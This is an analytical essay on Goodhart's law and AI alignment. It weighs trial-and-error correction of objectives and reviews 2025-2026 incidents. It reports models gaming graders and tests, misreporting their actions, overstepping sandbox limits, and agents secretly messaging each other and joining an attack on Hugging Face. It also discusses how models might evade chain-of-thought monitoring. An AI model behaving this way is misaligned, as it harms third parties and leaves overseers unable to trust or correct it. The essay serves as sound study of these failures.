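| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

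The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before reading any documents, so the documents didn't cause it to lie. The results show that it would mostly stop lying if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and that its developers' wish for honesty had little effect when the grader rewarded something else. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

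### What the test shows about premise 1

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Shah's view, in which a policy only executes fixed habits. When the researchers changed a belief, the model's behaviour changed in the direction one would expect if it had a fairly stable aim of satisfying the grader. To that extent, the late checkpoint's beliefs and goals were separate in the way premise 1 requires.

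The goal of satisfying a grader also resembles the goals that are dangerous in the classic argument. A network with this goal will use whatever it learns about the grader, including the grader's mistakes. More accurate beliefs therefore lead it to exploit U more, as they do for the modular agent, although the network contains no copy of U and has to infer what U rewards.

There are several reasons not to conclude much more than this. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, unlike the models that companies release, and the tests covered mainly programming, where reinforcement learning is heaviest. Training a model on 20 million tokens of fiction can have side effects, and both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from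 one that seeks approval to avoid being modified and keep some other goal. Finally, a disposition to satisfy graders could be an unusually general heuristic, and nothing in the experiment shows that the models search over plans.

Much of what people call reward hacking consists of finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to a set of tests directly into a program. A habit of making tests pass would explain this equally well as a desire for reward. A model that wanted reward for its own sake would prefer to alter the reward directly, and there is little evidence that models do. Anthropic once tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function, and the model did so in well under 1% of trials.

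Højmark and colleagues collect several reports from 2026 that suggest other recent models have some awareness of graders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had helped the model earn reward. This result is more direct evidence than anything a model writes about its motives, because "to get a high reward, I should do this" might only mean "to do this well".

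Training on reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The same kind of training can therefore have very different effects on different networks.

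Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 studies in which models that had learned to hack rewards behaved worse on prompts unlike those in their training. This counts against premise 1. If engineers gave a modular agent a bad scoring rule for programming tests, it would cheat on the tests, but the rule would not affect its answers to unrelated questions. In a trained network, a faulty reward for one task can apparently change behaviour in other situations. Inoculation prompting depends on the same fact. Developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that what they reward no longer conflicts with what they ask for, and this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour. Nothing they told a modular agent would make its U less wrong.

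### Which version of the argument survives

Reward shapes a network without becoming part of it, and the network's skills and goals develop together, so the version of the argument that treats every trained network as a planner with U as a separate component is wrong. Premise 1 is close to true for systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or that search with a world model and a fixed scoring function. For those systems, the rest of the argument is unchanged.

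A version of the Goodhart argument applies to trained networks in general, with the training process as the optimiser. Engineers choose a U that is slightly wrong, train harder or with larger networks, and get behaviour that exploits the errors. There is good evidence for this, and it requires no assumptions about what happens inside the network. The evidence supports a fall in V on tasks like those in training, but doesn't establish how the network will act on other tasks.

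In the alarming part of the classic argument, a system keeps finding new ways to raise its score that nobody rewarded it for. This requires a network that has learned both to plan and to pursue the score or something close to it. The o3 results make this more credible than it was when Shah gave his interview, at least for models under heavy reinforcement learning. But such a network has a learned goal that nobody wrote down, so the guarantees about U, such as the limit of 2e on the loss, may not apply. For example, if an agent has learned to run right because the coin was always there, its loss can be total when somebody moves the coin.

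## Correcting the objective by trial and error

If an engineer sees an agent run right, away from a coin that somebody has moved, she will probably put the coin in random places the next time she trains it. She can do this without knowing what goal the first version learned. Premise 3 omits this step because it assumes that engineers improve an agent's beliefs and planner while U stays the same. In practice, engineers work in a development loop in which they build a version, test it, correct what went wrong and build the next one. The correction often changes U, or the examples and ratings from which the system learns.

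If the loop works well, there may be little harm even if premises 4 and 5 are true of every version. Any fixed U would fail under enough optimisation pressure, but engineers would replace each U before the pressure got that high.

### Goals and abilities that develop together

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks an AI system's goals and abilities are developed together. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), he says the classic argument wrongly treats making AI systems more intelligent and working out what goals to give them as separate projects, with disaster if the first finishes before the second. For example, a thermostat contains a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts off the current. Fitting the strip makes the device behave as if it were trying to keep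 the temperature steady, and also makes it able to do so. In reinforcement learning, a network starts by acting more or less at random, and the same feedback gives it both something like a goal and the skill to reach it.

Garfinkel's main example is a house-cleaning robot that developers reward for reducing dust. In simulation, it throws out valuable objects because they are dusty and tears open couch cushions to get at the dust inside. The developers can add a rule about what to throw away, but they will struggle to write one that separates rubbish from everything else. Until they find a better way to convey what people want from a clean house, for instance by learning from human feedback or demonstrations, they have no robot that anyone would buy. They would therefore notice the faulty goal long before the robot became superintelligent.

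Trial and error also weakens the argument that a very capable agent will probably do terrible things because most possible goals would lead it to do them. Garfinkel replies that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody predicts that engineers will build aeroplanes with open windows. The likely outcome depends on which designs the engineering process favours.

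His claim fits building a new product better than making an existing one more capable. A faster computer makes a chess program better at winning without changing its objective. Letting a best-of-n system compare 60,000 answers instead of 100 doesn't change its reward model either. In these cases capability improves while U stays fixed, as in premise 3, and the engineers learn of a problem only if they check the results.

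Garfinkel also describes one way his argument could fail, which he calls an "unhappy valley". If developers used crude methods to build a system that plans cities, it would produce nonsense and nobody would use it. With somewhat better methods, the system might act much as a human planner would while still pursuing a slightly different goal, and nobody would notice because the consequences of a city plan are so hard to see. The faulty goal would then no longer delay the product. He adds that a person who wanted to cause destruction might keep improving a system that everyone else would abandon.

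### Small failures before large ones

Shah's case for trial and error depends on less severe failures coming first. In the AI Impacts interview, he guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that AI wouldn't cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so developers would learn from systems' earlier failures before any system could fail badly enough to cause extinction.

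Shah expected developers to deal with the causes of failures and not just patch the symptoms and redeploy, though he said he was fairly confident that other researchers would disagree with him about this. He gave the example of fairness, which researchers studied extensively after someone noticed that AI systems weren't particularly fair. Developers kept deploying the systems meanwhile, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. The example shows that researchers work on a failure once they notice it, but Shah didn't claim that their work had removed the cause.

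A system might also hide its failures. Shah thought that extinction caused by AI would almost certainly involve deception, since people would otherwise switch the system off. But he strongly expected that some earlier system would have tried to deceive people when less was at stake. When an interviewer suggested that developers might not recognise the problem, Shah considered that they might mistake attempted deception for an ordinary error on unfamiliar input. He thought an investigation would probably reveal the truth, though he had no particular argument that it must.

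Shah used "gradual" to mean that capability rises in small steps, however quickly the steps follow one another. He pictured a system twice as capable as a person, then one three times as capable, then four. He put the chance of doom at around 70% or more if the best system went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, but said he had little confidence in that number because he couldn't picture such a world.

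Both men also assume that behaviour changes in small steps. Garfinkel, who said he was no expert, told Lempel and colleagues that small changes to a network's parameters typically don't produce radically different behaviour. This may well be true during a single training run, but engineers who run the loop mostly compare one release with the next, and changes between releases can be large. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, true utility fell suddenly under four of the nine proxies when the network reached a certain size.

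### How often the proxy has to change

Besides their theorems about an incomplete proxy that never changes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse what happens when people keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, a person sees everything the agent has done so far and either gives it a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the agent off.

Without further assumptions, this method can't guarantee the person any gain. Before the first review, the agent might destroy a huge amount of something U omits in order to slightly increase something U includes. She can therefore guarantee nothing better than the zero gain she gets by switching the agent off immediately.

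They then assume that the agent is efficient, which means that it never wastes resources. It may still reduce something that U omits, but it puts everything it frees up into what U counts. The person now has a good strategy. For each attribute she works out

sensitivity = (rise in V from a little more of the attribute) ÷ (budget that it uses)

and fills the proxy with the attributes that have the highest sensitivities. Close to the present state, every efficient trade then moves resources from things that matter less to things that matter more, so whenever U rises, V rises as well. Once the agent has changed the world enough to alter the ranking, she chooses a new proxy.

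On the estate, the owner's utility starts out twice as sensitive to wheat as to woodland, so counting only wheat is the right choice at first, even though the agent would eventually leave no trees if nobody revised the objective. The two sensitivities become equal at 25 units each, and the owner should stop the agent at that point.

The closer the estate is to that point, the less time she can wait between reviews. V is the same at equal distances on either side of the point, so at the start she gains from any step shorter than 30 units. After 10 units of conversion, the step must be shorter than 10 units for her to gain, and after 14 it must be shorter than 2. In the general result, the distance the agent moves between reviews, which is its speed multiplied by the time between them, must stay within the region where the current proxy can be trusted. An agent that works ten times as fast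 therefore needs reviews ten times as often.

The guarantee ends when the leading attributes tie, which can happen before V reaches its maximum. Add ponds to the estate, with √ponds as a third term in V, and let the proxy include just one good. With 10 units of wheat, 10 of woodland and 30 of ponds, wheat and woodland tie. V is then 11.80, while equal shares would give 12.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can reach the best state if the agent can leave everything outside the proxy exactly as it was. At each review, people let the agent trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one. The researchers expect such an agent to be hard to build, because people would have to protect many attributes that they can't list.

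This is the most exact argument for the loop, and it requires much less than a correct utility function. The owner needs to know which goods matter most to her at the moment, but not what she would want in states far from the present one. The argument assumes that she judges this correctly at every review and that the agent never interferes with her power to change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call that power the key to the solution, but their model doesn't cover how to keep it. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the trusted region, which the owner could calculate above only because she knew V everywhere.

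### Four releases

Engineers usually can't review a system continuously, so they release a version, see how it does and then release a stronger one. Suppose U is still the amount of wheat, and the makers of the wheat agent release four versions, each able to convert more of the same estate than the last.

| Release | Woodland converted so far | U | V | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 9.79 | +0.30 |
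| 2 | 15 | 25 | 10.00 | +0.21 |
| 3 | 25 | 35 | 9.79 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 7.07 | −2.72 |

Engineers who measure V after every release see a small fall at the third and can repair U before the fourth. If they skip a release and go from 15 units to 40, their first clear warning is a loss of 2.93. The only earlier hint is that the second release gained less per unit of woodland than the first, but many successful products also improve more slowly as they mature. Engineers who measure only wheat see steady progress all the way to 50 units.

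Even engineers who measure V could overlook the problem with the third release. Its V is still 0.30 above where the estate began, so the estate looks better off with the agent than without it. If their measurements of V are typically off by half a point, they also can't distinguish a fall of 0.21 from noise.

The example suggests five conditions for the loop to work:

1. The failure is visible. Somebody measures V, or something that falls along with it, precisely enough to notice.
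2. The failure is survivable. Afterwards there are still people who can change U, and enough is left to be worth saving.
3. The engineers diagnose it correctly. A fall of 0.21 could easily pass for the effect of a wet summer.
4. The repair reaches the cause. Suppose the engineers add 1.1 × woodland to U. The agent stops clearing trees at once, and the tests look fine. But a fixed weight still ignores scarcity, so when a later release learns to plant trees, it turns every wheat field into woodland, and V falls to 7.07 again.
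5. The repair comes before the next gain in capability. If it takes a year to trace and fix a fault while a stronger version comes out every four months, about three stronger versions will go out with the fault still in them.

The second condition differs from the rest because engineers who survive a failure can try again. If each of the other four conditions independently holds 90% of the time, one round of the loop removes a fault about 66% of the time, and only 4% of faults remain after three rounds. If the engineers get only one round, 34% remain. The 4% figure is probably too low, because tests that missed a fault once are likely to miss it again.

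### Testing until the problems disappear

One argument against relying on the loop is that it can make faults harder to see. A manager who cuts programmers' pay for every error message on her dashboard will see fewer messages, partly because the programmers fix errors and partly because their software stops reporting them. Training a system on human ratings creates a similar pressure, because the ratings discourage only the faults that raters notice.

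Suppose the estate's owner judges her woodland by what she can see from the house, and the engineers reject any version of the agent that leaves a visible gap. One version stops after converting 15 units and ends with 25 units of wheat. Another clears everything except a belt of trees 5 units deep along the drive and ends with 45 units of wheat. Both pass. If the engineers then keep the second version because its U is higher, V is 8.94, lower than if they had never built the agent.

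Testing can make a released system less likely to be faulty but more likely to have a hidden fault. For example, an engineer might have 100 candidate versions of a system, of which 20 are sound, 70 have a fault that testing would reveal and 10 have a fault that it would miss. If she releases one at random, the chance that it is faulty is 80%. If she keeps drawing until a version passes, the chance falls to 33%, because 10 of the 30 versions that can pass are faulty. But all of those faults are hidden, so the chance of a hidden fault rises from 10% to 33%. In this example, testing is worthwhile unless a hidden fault does more than three times as much harm as a visible one. That is surely not the case for a broken button on a website, but it might be for a fault in a system that runs a power grid.

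Engineers usually repair the version they have, however, instead of starting again from a random one. The result then depends on how often a repair hides the fault instead of removing it. Of the 100 versions, 17 end up with hidden faults if one repair in ten hides the fault, and 45 do if half of repairs hide it. Some researchers object that the whole argument treats the loop as either working or failing, when training on ratings does some of each. That seems right, and it means the important number is the share of repairs that hide faults, which nobody seems to know for real systems.

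Another reply is that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. The usual answer is that until recently no organisation could do irreparable harm, so each hidden problem eventually came to light in a disaster that people could recover from. If so, the past success of trial and error depended more on people being able to recover from problems than on their noticing them.

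Faults can also go unnoticed without any pressure to conceal them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no engine test would have shown that its exhaust harmed the people who breathed it over decades. A design for a cheap power source could pass every test its users thought of and still be easy to turn into a bomb. People could ask an AI system what they had forgotten to test, but they would then have to judge the answer. Someone who has never seen an explosive could check whether a warning about a grey powder was true only by lighting the powder.

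### Goals that resist trial and error

A patient engineer could measure V on the estate, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that much of what people care about can't be measured this way, at least not soon enough to guide trial and error. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. That method can't help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick experiment reveals whether her victory would lead to the kind of society he wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it lets people search through an enormous number of strategies for improving whatever they can measure.

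He expects the development loop to work for a while. People will notice when a proxy misleads them, improve it and add restrictions against the worst abuses. But as the world fills with AI systems, this work becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people have to make the repairs by trial and error too. They then optimize the repairs for something measurable. For example, a system that checks crime statistics for manipulation might stay in use by making officials feel confident in the statistics.

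On this account, people may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while and experts disagree about whether the goals that AI systems pursue are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down also falls behind its rivals. By the time the answer is clear, people may be unable to go back. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano says that eventually "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes", because by then AI systems do nearly all the work in the world and don't want anyone to undo the changes.

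A commenter on the essay thinks people would catch on sooner. A system built to reduce crime might begin by making the crime report form longer, and people would quickly see through it. Its developers would have to patch it many times before it found a method that nobody noticed. A system that controls traffic lights would likewise cause several crashes that were plainly its fault before it learned to cause only those that could be blamed on someone else. The commenter expects these early failures to make people distrustful and slow the spread of such systems. But the examples also show how patching selects for hidden faults. The outcome depends on whether people respond to the crashes by withdrawing the system and rethinking its goal, or only by penalising that kind of crash.

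Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubts that the slow decline would last. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI systems would use them to build better ones and reverse the earlier damage. If people had already lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano says in the same discussion that his median expectation is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he is describing what failure would look like and doesn't claim that it is the most likely outcome.

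The essay offers plausible mechanisms but no measurements. Governments and firms have long relied on misleading measures, and courts, journalists, auditors and competitors have corrected some of the results. This suggests that people can cope with imperfect proxies when the institutions pursuing them change at human speed. It is weaker evidence about institutions that change faster than auditors can study them, which is the case that worries Christiano.

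### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's objection to trial and error concerns the second condition. At some point, people will run their first system capable enough to overpower them if its goals are wrong. He calls this the first critical try. People might well solve the problem if they had unlimited retries, as they have solved other hard problems in science and engineering, but a failed first critical try would leave nobody alive to try again.

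In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano agrees with the first claim and rejects the second. He writes that solving a scientific problem without being able to learn from failures would be incredibly hard, but he expects people to be able to learn a lot.

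The two claims lead to very different estimates of the danger. On the estate, engineers who had seen the first three releases could fit a parabola to the three values of V and use it to forecast the fourth. The forecast would be about 8.7, a loss of 1.3 from the peak, when the true loss is 2.9. They would underestimate the damage by more than half, but they would know not to release the fourth version, even though nobody had ever seen the woodland disappear.

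The forecast works because the fourth release has the same fault as the third, to a greater degree. Earlier results help much less if a stronger agent fails in a new way. Suppose the fourth release is the first that can wait for its owner to go abroad before it clears the woodland. Earlier releases would give no sign of this, so a parabola fitted to their results would not predict it, and the fourth release would behave well in any test its owner attended.

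Researchers can get round part of this difficulty by deliberately producing the new kind of failure in a system too weak to do lasting harm. They might, for example, give a weak agent a schedule of its owner's absences and see whether it learns to exploit them. Experiments with gold reward models similarly let researchers observe over-optimisation where it does no harm. Such experiments may still be informative even though researchers have to think of a failure before they can stage it, and a weak system's version may have a different cause from a strong system's.

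### What each side would have to show

Anyone who relies on this loop of testing and repair has to show that it keeps pace with the system's growing capability. Dangerous faults must first appear in a mild form, at a capability level far enough below the severe form to allow at least one full round of testing and repair. The lessons from one version must also apply to the next. And whoever finds the fault needs the authority to hold back the next version, which depends on company policy and competition as much as on engineering. Shah thought competition would not stop developers from being careful, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. But his argument is weaker for harms that fall mostly on other people, and for developers who believe their own system is safe.

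A pessimist has less to prove in one respect, because trial and error fails if it misses a single fault that is beyond repair, even if it catches thousands of others. But the pessimist must show that such a fault is plausible. It would have to escape every test, including those in which researchers look for it, and then do enough damage to end the process of correction. It isn't enough to show that engineers overlook some faults, which they always have, or that a fault could in principle stay hidden. The more continuously capability grows, the longer the fault has to stay hidden and the more versions it has to survive undetected.

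Some pessimists go further and argue that the loop hardly deserves researchers' attention. If ordinary trial and error is enough to make AI safe, companies will do it anyway because customers complain about faulty products, so extra research matters only where trial and error fails. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the loop either handles a case by itself or can't handle it at all. If the loop's reliability is a matter of degree, then in some cases a better test, or one more round of correction before a deadline, determines whether it succeeds. People dispute how common these cases are. One critic of the loop considers them rare enough to neglect, but gives no estimate that would persuade someone with the opposite impression.

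Records of real faults could change minds on both sides. They would need to show whether a milder version of each fault had appeared earlier, whether the developers had found its cause, and whether it came back after they said they had fixed it. Faults that return in subtler forms after each repair would suggest that the loop is selecting for concealment, while a decline in faults even when outsiders look for them with new tests would suggest that the loop is removing them. A falling count on the developers' own tests would fit either explanation.

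## What the record of 2025 and 2026 shows

Developers described several such faults in detail in 2025 and 2026. Most of the accounts come from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose about its own systems, and all concern faults that somebody found, so they are better evidence of how faults arise and how well repairs work than of how many faults there are.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down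 usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To see how that can happen, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on the ratings, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. Moving 10 points of weight to the ratings leaves it ahead, 7.1 to 6.9, but moving another 10 puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.8.

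OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But in the trial, OpenAI judged the model by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial probably had the same error as the new reward signal. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

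OpenAI could see the problem two days after completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to holding back models over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. Restoring the previous version removed the effects of the update but didn't settle how to use ratings that reward agreement. OpenAI had been discussing flattery in GPT-4o before the update. An account written a week after the release can't show whether the flattery returned in later models.

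The case fits the classic argument only partly, because the engineers changed U and made it worse. Any revision meant to improve a proxy can introduce a new error. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is close to Christiano's worry about goals that nobody can measure quickly.

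The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) reports that a reward for a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with metaphors about creatures. As a result, versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins too often. The habit also got into the wider training data, so correcting the reward alone probably wouldn't have removed it.

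### Faulty yardsticks

The measures engineers use to check their models can be faulty too. For coding, developers long relied on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a change, which succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark, in which some tests rejected correct solutions and some problem descriptions were too vague. Three engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems.

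OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test, for instance, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, so all three had seen part of the benchmark in training.

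These faults matter most for the highest scores. If the other 418 problems are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. To score above 83.6%, a model would have to pass faulty tests, which is much easier if it has memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The benchmark seems to show the extremal effect, since it was useful for comparing weaker models but poor for comparing the strongest.

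OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The pass rate of leading models on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

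The original benchmark, its repaired version and its replacement all had tests that were too strict and descriptions that were too vague. OpenAI says this happened because all three took their tasks from old software projects, where programmers had written the tests to check one particular change. Removing bad tasks one at a time did not fix that underlying problem. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, which would fix it.

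OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents now do part of the auditing, and they identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, with a researcher making the final judgement, compared with 34.1% for human engineers. Better models can therefore help people find errors in a proxy, though they can also exploit them. These errors affect more than rankings, because OpenAI also uses such scores to decide which safety precautions a model needs.

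### When the treatment of cheating decides the score

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended on what METR did with such attempts:

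| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these is clearly its real ability, because nobody knows how it would have done in those four attempts if it had tried honestly.

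METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Those benchmarks may also have faults.

*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own safety document for Sol acknowledged that the model cheated. METR found this openness reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Researchers have found that training against a visible sign of a fault can remove the sign without fixing the fault. METR would therefore become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they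 might have learned to avoid detection.

This reasoning is sensible, but it makes a fall in visible faults hard to interpret. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't show whether a model has only learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. The reassurance also depended partly on OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use. Two weeks later, a much more serious failure occurred during tests that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover.

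### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity test on several of its models, intending the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

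The proxy was the score on the test, and many agents had no honest way to raise it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An agent that recognises an impossible task and stops does what its developers would want, but it gets no points.

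OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI confirms that its scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

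Unlike in the classic story of Goodhart's law, the agents pursued their own mistaken idea of U, and the real U didn't rise. If they had understood the scorer better, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated.

In other respects the agents resembled the agent that knows what its owner wants and does something else. They often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined it. Some refused on ethical grounds. A modular agent that compared plans only by their test score would have had no reason to refuse, so the score alone can't explain how these networks behaved.

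Some evidence also supports premise 4, that stronger optimisation finds the errors in U. OpenAI reports that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main participants, and that some tried riskier strategies as their reasoning effort increased. But impossible tasks could cause both long reasoning and cheating, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning effort. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code as the run progressed, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

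### A warning that didn't reach the right people

A milder version of the failure had come first, as Shah expected. Agents in training began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed both such messages and unauthorized internet access. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected system. This also erased the messages, but the leaders of the response didn't know how significant they were. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

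OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. About eight weeks had passed between the first observation by staff and an effective response. OpenAI had misdiagnosed the fault, and its first repair treated a symptom. In a technical report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

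### Faulty objectives and faulty containment

Some of what went wrong in July had nothing to do with a proxy. The test environment had unknown security flaws, and OpenAI hadn't applied all the safeguards that protect its released products. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

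These were failures of containment, not evidence for Goodhart's law, but they affect how much harm a faulty objective can cause. In a secure environment, the same agents would probably have produced only worthless test scores. A hole in the environment would also have mattered much less if no agent had tried to cheat.

The two kinds of fault need different repairs, and OpenAI announced both. To improve containment, it isolated its test environments better and required chain-of-thought monitoring in tool-using training and tests of its more capable models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. To improve the objective, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that reward an agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the cause more directly because it rewards the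 honest response to an impossible task, but it still depends on the graders correctly identifying which tasks are impossible.

OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and restarted a large training run on 28 August under stricter requirements. According to an OpenAI safety overview, the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally.

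Flaws in containment are probably easier to fix than flaws in what a model pursues. In NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, says alignment is "not something you can solve overnight". The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address its causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is a long time if the developer is already training its next model.

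In another, less serious containment failure in September, an OpenAI agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, in the weeks after the July attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### The model that OpenAI held back

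On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking with users. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, didn't name.

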